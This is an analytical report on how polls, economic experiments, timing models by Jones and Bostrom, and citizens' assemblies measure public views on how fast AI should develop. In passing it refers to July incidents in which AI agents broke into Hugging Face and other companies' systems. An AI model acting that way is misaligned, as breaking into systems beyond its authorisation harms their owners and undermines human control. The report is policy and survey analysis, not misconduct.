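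*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The next month, when Fox offered "about the right pace" as an answer, only 59 per cent said that AI was moving too quickly. Opinion probably hadn't changed much in a month. If everyone who thought AI was moving too quickly had also chosen "careful" in December, then about half of the remaining voters had chosen it too. Many of them must have been fairly content with the pace but still in favour of care.

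The December question is relevant to Trump's main argument because it named China, and still only a fifth of voters chose speed. But "careful" is a flattering word that few people will say they oppose. A tougher question would be whether to slow down even if China then took the lead.

Other questions that mention a cost have a similar weakness. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were against. For the 77 per cent who wanted companies to slow down or stop, the slowdown is hardly a cost. AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults rated human control of AI as very or extremely important, and slightly under half said the same of competing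 with China. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the ratings do not show what anyone would give up for a slower pace.

Pollsters can also leave out "not sure", which can create an apparent swing in opinion. On 9–11 May, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right and 2 per cent that it was too slow. These add up to 100, so respondents apparently could not say that they did not know. In a poll that began less than three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported 65, 22 and 1 per cent, which leaves 12 per cent who chose none of the three. Among people who gave one of the three answers, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly, from 71 to 74 per cent, even though it fell by 6 points among all respondents. In the first poll, people who were unsure had probably split about evenly between "too fast" and "about right".

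Pew's February poll let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. A government that wanted to know whether a majority favours a slower pace would have to decide beforehand whether to include such people in the total. In Pew's poll, the majority is 63 per cent if they are included and 75 per cent if they are not.

### Statements that invite agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, either to be polite or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It can inflate support for a slowdown in a poll that asks whether people agree that AI should slow down, but it does not affect a question like AP-NORC's, which has no statement to agree with.

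The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) uses both formats. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through online panels that people join by choice. In its agree-or-disagree items, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 per cent agreed that companies must demonstrate control over AI smarter than humans before they build it. These figures are among the highest in any of the surveys, as expected from a format that encourages agreement.

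Pollsters usually test for a bias towards agreeing by reversing the statement. They read one random half of the sample "companies should wait until they can show control" and the other half "companies should be free to build without showing control first". Suppose 82 per cent of the first group agree, and 40 per cent of the second. The shares add up to 122 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of people would agree with whichever statement they heard. The true share in favour of waiting would then lie between 60 and 82 per cent. If only 18 per cent of the second group agreed, there would be no sign of bias.

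YouGov's poll at the turn of June suggests that the bias towards agreeing has limits. Respondents saw five statements about AI without being told who had made them. Some 83 per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI cannot know what love, work or friendship mean, and 65 per cent agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. But only 22 per cent agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and half disagreed. People who say yes to everything would have agreed with that too, so they cannot make up most of an 82 per cent majority.

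The AI Policy Institute framed most of its other policy questions as a choice between an option and the strongest objection to it. In that format, voters still preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. CBS found something similar, with only 12 per cent saying yes to stopping without any conditions.

### How much people know, and how much they care

In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), more than half of Americans said they knew little about AI, with 34 per cent answering "just some" and 19 per cent "hardly anything". People who know little about a subject often form an opinion on the spot from what the question contains, which would help to explain why six extra words could matter so much. Answers of "too fast" may also partly reflect surprise. In the same survey, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 38 per cent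 said its pace was about what they had expected.

In a study of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it, so ignorance does not obviously push people towards caution. Weak knowledge also matters more for people's estimates of the risk than for how much risk they will tolerate, though few pollsters distinguish between the two.

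Politicians can safely ignore a majority that does not vote on the subject. In January, respondents to a Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although no other issue had climbed as far in the previous year. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races by October. Even so, a voter may say in a survey that AI is moving too fast and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Pollsters rarely record how strongly people hold their views, so a hasty answer counts as much as a settled conviction.

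### Before and after the July break-ins

Americans' views of AI had worsened before agents attacked Hugging Face. In March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In late September, after the break-ins and the warnings from chief executives, the figure was 53 per cent. According to Gallup (2026), the share expecting more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

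YouGov's question about the speed of AI provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The share answering "too quickly" rose from 65 per cent at the turn of June to 71 per cent in October, but only from 74 to 76 per cent if those who did not know are excluded. The October poll also covered only registered voters. The incidents therefore seem to have changed the overall figure very little.

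Within the overall results, the two parties' views diverged. The table shows the share in each party who said AI was moving too fast or, in the CBS poll, wanted companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac did not publish results by party.

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 |
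| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | Counted with the party they lean to | 54% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 |

Republicans and Democrats were never more than 10 points apart in polls before the summer. They were at least 22 points apart in the three later polls, all taken after Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September. By then, Democrats were using this against him in the midterm campaign. The gap may have widened because Republicans followed their president and Democrats opposed him. This is an inference from the timing, since no pollster asked an identical question in the week before and the week after he rejected the slowdown. It still fits the figures better than the break-ins do. Alarm about rogue agents would have pushed both parties in the same direction, but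 between June and October the Republican share fell by 7 points while the Democratic share rose by 11.

Trust shows a similar pattern. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Pew found that 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. Opinion on the pace of AI may shift in the same way when the presidency next changes party.

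AI is still less partisan than most subjects. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking" given how much the parties differ on almost everything else. Most Republicans said AI was moving too fast in both AP-NORC's poll and YouGov's October poll. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from late September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

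Interviewing the same people again tracks such changes better, because a new sample can differ from the old one by chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed largely the same group of about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. Among those aged 65 and over, the share with a negative view of AI barely fell, from 32 to 30 per cent. A third round this winter would show who changed their minds after September and whether they followed their party.

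### Seven countries, including China, India and South Africa

Most polls on the speed of AI come from the United States, while the limits that Landemore and Tang or One Project have in mind would cover the world. The broadest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. A commercial firm recruited them online, with quotas for age, gender and education. These quotas cannot correct for the absence of people who are not online, which matters more in India and South Africa than in Germany.

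In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly combined three features in each proposal: whether it aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether it came from governments or technology firms, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Because the combinations are random, if people choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be what attracts them. Respondents don't have to agree with a statement, and since each proposal has several features, it is less obvious which answer would sound respectable.

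Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 per cent against 44. This effect was about four times as large as that of who wrote the rules or how far the rules reached. The preference is still much weaker than the American majorities of 70 or 80 per cent suggest.

The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.072, against a preset threshold of 0.05). Yet China was also among the countries where people most strongly agreed that AI needs regulation. Evidently people can want regulation without wanting caution, since a state can regulate AI in order to develop it faster. Agreement on the need for regulation was lowest in India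 and South Africa, though still substantial.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Popular demand for shared limits is therefore weakest in the two countries that would most need to accept them, which weakens the hope that public opinion will end the AI race. But respondents were choosing between general proposals, and might answer differently if offered a slowdown that also bound the rival country.

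Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about pace. Safety and innovation often conflict, but a person who chose safety could have been thinking of better checks on police software, not how fast a laboratory trains its next model. South Africa is the only African country in the study, and its results can't represent opinion in Nigeria or Kenya. It remains much less clear whether people in Africa, India or China think AI is developing too fast than whether Americans do.

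### How much slower, for how long, and at whose order

The 43 per cent who told CBS "slow down" may disagree about how much. One might want a company to spend an extra two weeks testing each model before release, while another might want two years between one frontier model and the next. CBS would record the same answer for both, but a rule that satisfied the first would not seem like a slowdown to the second. "Slower" also depends on the speed at the time of asking, so the same answer would call for a different limit a year later.

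None of the five pollsters asked how fast people wanted AI to develop or how long a pause should last. Quinnipiac came closest with a condition for ending a pause, but "until their safety can be evaluated" doesn't specify who would do the evaluating or what would happen if the result were bad. A laboratory could cite the 77 per cent result to argue that the condition is already met because outside evaluators test its models, while a campaigner could cite it to argue for an indefinite pause because nobody knows how to evaluate a superintelligence.

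Fox asked about use and the other pollsters asked about development. None asked whether a company should be allowed to train a stronger model if it kept the model in-house, a question the July break-ins made urgent.

The questions about pace do not show who the public thinks should impose a limit. Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies *should* do, so respondents could have had either voluntary restraint or a law in mind. When Fox asked voters in December who should regulate AI, there was little agreement. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Pew found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

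Most adults distrust the leaders of AI companies too. In the Quinnipiac survey, 77 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the people who lead them. At least 51 per cent must therefore want a slowdown or stop but not trust the companies' leaders to carry it out.

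## What people do, and what they would trade for speed

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Yet ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Contractor and Reyes. A sceptic about the polls could say that people who complain about AI but use it anyway have shown what they really want.

Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, because it lets them infer what people want from what they do. Polls record stated preference, or what people say they want. There are good reasons to trust behaviour. People give up nothing by answering a pollster, while using a product takes time and sometimes money. Users also know the product first-hand, whereas many poll respondents say they know little about AI.

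But a choice reveals a preference only between the options on offer. A ChatGPT user can choose whether to use today's model, but not when the next one is released, so she may use ChatGPT every day and still want companies to take another year over the next model. Use is better evidence of how fast people want AI to be deployed, but it can still mislead if people use a product mainly because everyone around them does.

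### Paying to leave, and paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To get honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw an offer at random, and that a student would receive it only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. This gave each student a reason to state her true amount. A student who would settle for $50, for example, would miss out on an offer of $60 if she asked for $80, and might have to deactivate her accounts for $30 if she asked for $20.

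The students then considered leaving together. In one version, the experimenters would also ask the other participants at their university to leave in return for money. In another, all participants would deactivate their accounts at the same time, and students could either ask for payment or give up money to make it happen. The table shows current users' average answers, taken from the researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

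| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Want to receive $55 | Want to receive $47 |
| The student leaves, and others get an offer to leave too | Want to receive $39 | Want to receive $37 |
| All participating students leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row shows that the average user would give up $24 to be rid of TikTok if the others went too, although the first row alone suggests that TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users. Together the two figures imply that being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for her than being on a campus where no participant has it. She stays on TikTok to avoid that loss. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, though they would prefer that it did not exist.

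A general dislike of technology companies does not explain the result, because the researchers found no trap when they repeated the exercise with map apps. Only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without map apps. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76 per cent said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The equivalent figure for TikTok was 40 per cent.

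Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Some 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent put a negative value on having it on campus for those four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Many who wanted a month's break among fellow students evidently did not want TikTok abolished. College students may also feel more social pressure than older adults.

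One question in an earlier version of the paper (2023) is closer to the subject of pace. Bursztyn and colleagues asked Americans whether they would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every year or every other year. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent chose every other year, although by revealed preference alone they would count as satisfied customers. No money depended on their answers, though. Slower phone releases also do owners very little harm, while slower AI might deprive some people of a medical treatment.

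### Parents and homework

No published experiment appears to have asked people who use AI what they would pay for everybody to give it up. The nearest equivalent, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), concerns schoolwork. About 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom stated the most they would pay for a $60, three-month premium AI subscription for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area used AI. As in the social media study, the researchers backed the answers with real money and subscriptions.

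Parents offered $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in AI use among other teenagers. Between the lowest and highest scenarios, the offer rose by about $11, or more than 60 per cent. Parents still offered up to about $18 when only one teenager in five used AI, so pressure from other families explains only part of the demand.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's minds, but they offered just as much for the subscription. Their views on policy did change, with 57 per cent saying they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the parents who had heard only about the benefits.

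The warning changed what parents wanted for all children but had no visible effect on what they would buy for their own, which makes it hard to infer the public's wishes from sales figures. The study has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026). Its question about a world without student AI was hypothetical, so it does not show how much parents would give up to get one. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* adds that, among parents who backed a ban but let their child use AI, only 20 per cent mentioned a fear of falling behind. More than 70 per cent of parents said that AI would help their child in the short run. Some of them may be in a trap, while others are weighing a benefit now against a harm later.

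Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that when people's words and behaviour conflict, they would often want policy to follow their words. Many voters support compulsory recycling, for example, though few recycle before it becomes compulsory. That preference is reasonable where one person's effort achieves little unless others join in, as with AI in schools. It is less convincing where people can act alone. A man who says he wants less AI in his life but has it write his birthday cards could stop without anyone else's cooperation.

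Chatbots probably resemble TikTok for some purposes and map apps for others. A job applicant may use AI because other applicants do, while a tourist translating a menu benefits regardless of what others do. Researchers could test this by offering students money to give up AI for a month, first alone and then together with their whole university.

### Measuring how much people care

A willingness-to-pay survey measures what people would give up for a result, so it records how strongly they want it as well as which side they are on. Suppose two neighbours would each pay $10 a year for slower AI, and a third would pay $100 a year to keep the present pace. A poll would show two to one for slowing down, but the total amounts offered would favour the present pace by $100 to $20. Whoever chooses the voting rule has to decide whether a collective decision should take account of such differences.

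People find it hard to say how much they would pay for something they have never bought. In a choice experiment, they instead choose between packages that each include a price. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study also chose between packages, but those packages had no price, so the results do not show how much innovation anyone would give up for safety.

Including a price would let a researcher estimate the value of delay in dollars. For example, she could ask people to choose between packages that vary the waiting period before each new frontier model and the yearly cost to a household. If thousands of choices showed that each month of waiting adds 0.05 to a package's appeal and each $100 of cost subtracts 0.10, a month of delay would be worth $50 a year to the average respondent, and six months would be worth $300.

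In the standard statistical model, the share of people who choose a package is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is its lead in appeal over the alternative. A six-month wait that costs $100 leads the present pace by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so about 55 per cent would choose it. At $300 the lead disappears and respondents split evenly, so above that cost most people would no longer choose the delay. At $500, only 45 per cent would.

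Adding up what people say they would pay favours the rich, who can offer more money than poor people who care just as much. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about a different sacrifice, such as waiting longer for a cancer drug. A second problem is that researchers can't make a company like OpenAI slow down in return for a respondent's money. Answers about the pace of frontier development will therefore stay hypothetical, and people offer more when they don't have to pay. Bursztyn and colleagues, by contrast, could promise to shut down accounts across a campus if two-thirds of its students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this happening at about 45 per cent.

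### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even people who had studied the question for years, and who all answered honestly, would not agree on a speed. The economist Charles Jones has built a simple model that shows why. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. One more year is worth the danger as long as

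δ × *v* < *g*

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. The AI is then worth starting only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent.

Growth changes this calculation, because people who live better have more to lose. A common assumption is that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If so, at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should carry on until *v* reaches 10. That requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^−0.4, or about one in three.

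If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, δ × *v* is 12 per cent, which is more than the growth AI would bring, so society should not start. Of two people with identical values, then, one who puts the risk at 1 per cent would choose 40 years of rapid AI, while one who puts it at 2 per cent would choose none. Jones acknowledges making up both numbers to illustrate the point.

How long a person would let AI run depends on how they value consumption as much as on their estimate of the risk. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than the logarithm implies (in Jones's notation, a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the person who believes in the 1 per cent risk would stop after four and a half years. In this version *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is a person's consumption relative to the American average. Someone with half the average has a *v* of 2.5 and should tolerate a yearly risk of up to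 4 per cent, whereas someone with twice the average should tolerate less than 0.8 per cent. This loosely fits the weaker preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found in Brazil, South Africa and India, although those countries differ from the West in more than income.

Better health would justify taking far more risk than greater wealth would. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble taken when society adopts the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1 per cent, because there is a limit to how much anyone can benefit from consuming more. But if the AI also halved death rates, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent.

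Giving more weight to future people can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In the case with infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health, since extinction would destroy more. If AI halves death rates, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. The 91 per cent figure may make readers distrust the model. Jones notes that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would reject.

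### How long to wait for safer AI

Jones leaves out the main argument for slowing down, which is that researchers could use the time to make AI safer. This argument is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares them to a patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, the surgeon may improve, but the illness may kill them first.

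Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. Few people would take such a bet, and Bostrom grants that most would refuse even a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Later versions of his model allow for this caution, which makes the best delay somewhat longer.

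The version with delay is more useful. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. From the point of view of her own life expectancy, the best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies Bostrom's formula to three people who agree on all the facts. Each believes that a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

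| Years of life left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

Someone with ten years left to live can't wait as long for AI as someone with sixty. More evidence would not make them agree on the pace, because they already believe the same things. Bostrom also expects people who are poor or ill to want AI sooner, since they have less to lose.

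The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. For the person with 40 years left, it is about nine years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but under four years if the risk falls by half each year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, her best choice is to launch at once, since waiting achieves too little. People could therefore oppose a long pause either because they expect safety research to move quickly or because they think it is getting nowhere.

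Bostrom also separates development from deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best course is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. People who would stop companies from training stronger models want nearly the reverse. Bostrom's approach depends on the finished system staying under control while researchers study it, which the July break-ins put in doubt.

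*Full speed ahead*, by Haggstrom, calls the position taken in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration, even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he sees the paper's standpoint as only one part of a more complex view. The paper says that no particular policy follows from it.

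### Whether a model could replace the public

If a government skipped the surveys and adopted whatever pace such a model produced from the best available numbers, its choice would depend heavily on an uncertain risk estimate. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent a year changes the result from four decades of AI to none, and expert estimates differ by far more than that. The calculations can also go wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to work out how long a pause should last, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code. The corrected results supported pauses that the original results did not.

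The models also depend on what people value, so better estimates alone would not be enough. Jones's figure for the value of a year of life ultimately comes from people's own choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Modellers must either ask people how averse they are to risk and how much they care about future generations, or guess.

Such guesses can go badly wrong, as Bostrom's own evidence shows. He cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would make decisions for them consistently underestimated this reluctance. If those close to a patient misjudge this, an economist is unlikely to do better for a whole country. Bostrom also accepts that people care about more than their own lifespan.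 His formula implies that a woman of 80 should want superintelligence soon, but she may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

The models are more useful for deciding what to ask. A pollster could replace "Is AI moving too fast?" with "What chance of catastrophe would you accept in return for a cure for most cancers?" and then ask how the answer would change if the cure came ten years later. The answers would suit the kind of rule Bostrom's formula implies, which lets a company go ahead once the risk has fallen below a set level, whatever the date. Such a rule would not need revising each time the estimates changed, but someone with no stake in the result would still have to measure the risk.

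## Citizens' assemblies and consultations run by AI

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls can show what people would conclude after hearing evidence and arguing with others who disagree, which ordinary polls and economic models don't. In a deliberative poll, a larger random sample discusses the question and researchers measure how its opinions change.

### Three weekends in Snohomish County

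In the spring of 2026 Snohomish County, home to about 870,000 people north of Seattle, held an assembly on how its government should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, organised the assembly. Journalists had earlier found that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and even to draft policy, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

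Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and handed out about 250 more through social services to reach people without a permanent address (Barrett and Greene, *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 2026). It then picked 40 of the people who replied, so that the group resembled the county in age, gender, race and place of residence. This balancing matters because volunteers are rarely typical. If a quarter of a county's adults are under 35 but only a tenth of the volunteers are, the organisers can reserve ten of the 40 seats for under-35s and draw lots among them. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours of work. Thirty-two of the 40 turned up on the first day, and 29 stayed to the end.

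The members first heard from university researchers, a law professor, people from AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One member asked, "Why are we here if they're already using this?"

On the second weekend, participants worked in small groups, pinned ideas to the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group proposed that the county should drop any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time. Others thought residents should tolerate an error rate closer to 5 per cent.

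On the last weekend the members edited the drafts on screens and voted anonymously by phone. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support, or 24 of the 29 votes, so any six members could block it. Thirty-five recommendations passed. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed by one vote, with 23 votes (79 per cent). Members voted unanimously for just one recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem.

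The county council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. It did not promise to adopt any. In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*.

The members came closest to addressing pace when they recommended that the county pilot each new AI application and extend it only if the pilot goes well. That would slow deployment, though only in the county's own offices. The assembly also discussed data centres, but one member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from their environmental effects. She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals in their spare time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print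 it as an appendix. The local measure most likely to slow the growth of AI came through ordinary politics. In late June, before the assembly had presented its report, the same council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, 2026).

### What France did with 149 proposals

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how much can go wrong after the vote, even when a government has made big promises. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery met over seven weekends to work out how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the results "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

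The convention made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends, and accepted the other 146. Ministers and legislators then weakened many of those. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged.

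In one of the 149 proposals, the members asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until the government had assessed their effects on health and the climate. The government auctioned the 5G frequencies anyway that autumn, about three months later. Macron, who had set up the assembly, mocked opponents of 5G for preferring oil lamps and the "Amish model".

Taiwan's deliberation on fraudulent AI advertisements in March 2024 had more effect. By July the parliament had passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers. But the ministry that organised the deliberation already wanted to act against fraud, whereas the French government wanted 5G. An assembly that asks for slower AI development is likely to meet the same resistance as the French one if its government regards AI as a race.

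### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to estimate what the whole public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Participants rate a fixed list of proposals before and after discussing them, and the researchers report how the ratings changed. Members of a citizens' assembly instead write their own proposals.

Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University ran one with Meta in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

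1. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were willing to take part in a weekend of online discussion.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of the willing people and kept back another 1,502 as a control group, which would only answer the surveys.
3. Participants received briefing materials that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
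4. They discussed the proposals in small video groups. Software ran the groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had stayed silent. Between these sessions, experts answered questions that the groups had agreed on.
5. The 1,545 people who took part answered the survey again, as did 1,108 people in the control group.

The researchers use a control group because opinion can change for reasons other than the discussion, such as a news story. If the share of participants who like a proposal rises by 7 points over the weekend, and the share in the control group rises by 2, the researchers would attribute only the remaining 5 points to the discussion.

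| Country | Participants | Thought AI has a positive impact, before and after | Had used a chatbot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

These are changes among the participants, not yet compared with the control group. In all four countries, people ended the weekend a little more favourable to AI, and many had evidently tried a chatbot by then. They also became more aware of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

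Participants in later forums were similarly positive but cautious about AI. In October 2024 Meta and Stanford consulted about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries came to see more benefits in AI, but wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to ask before remembering things about users. A year later Stanford ran a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, for 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but were more open to the latter if the user had to approve the final step.

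### The question nobody put to them

None of these forums asked how fast AI should advance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, a list of its work in this area, covers chatbots, agents and the accuracy of online information. The lab has also run a deliberation on AI-powered wearable devices, again with Meta. In October 2025 it held one on Colorado's AI law without a company partner, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists its subjects as AI in work, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and companies' legal duties.

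The forums held in 2023 and 2024 don't show whether discussion would reduce the majorities who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A weekend of discussion made participants 4 to 9 points more favourable to AI, but a person can think better of AI and still want it to slow down. The forums also took place long before agents broke into other companies' systems, and participants were discussing products they could use, which leads people to think about convenience more than catastrophe.

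In Snohomish County, members with opposite views moved towards each other. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, told KNKX that he had come to give more weight to its social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything", but came to see that AI could help with translation. She also said she now understood that stopping was "completely not an option". Her view may have changed because of what she learned, or because the county had asked *how* it should use AI without giving members the option of rejecting it.

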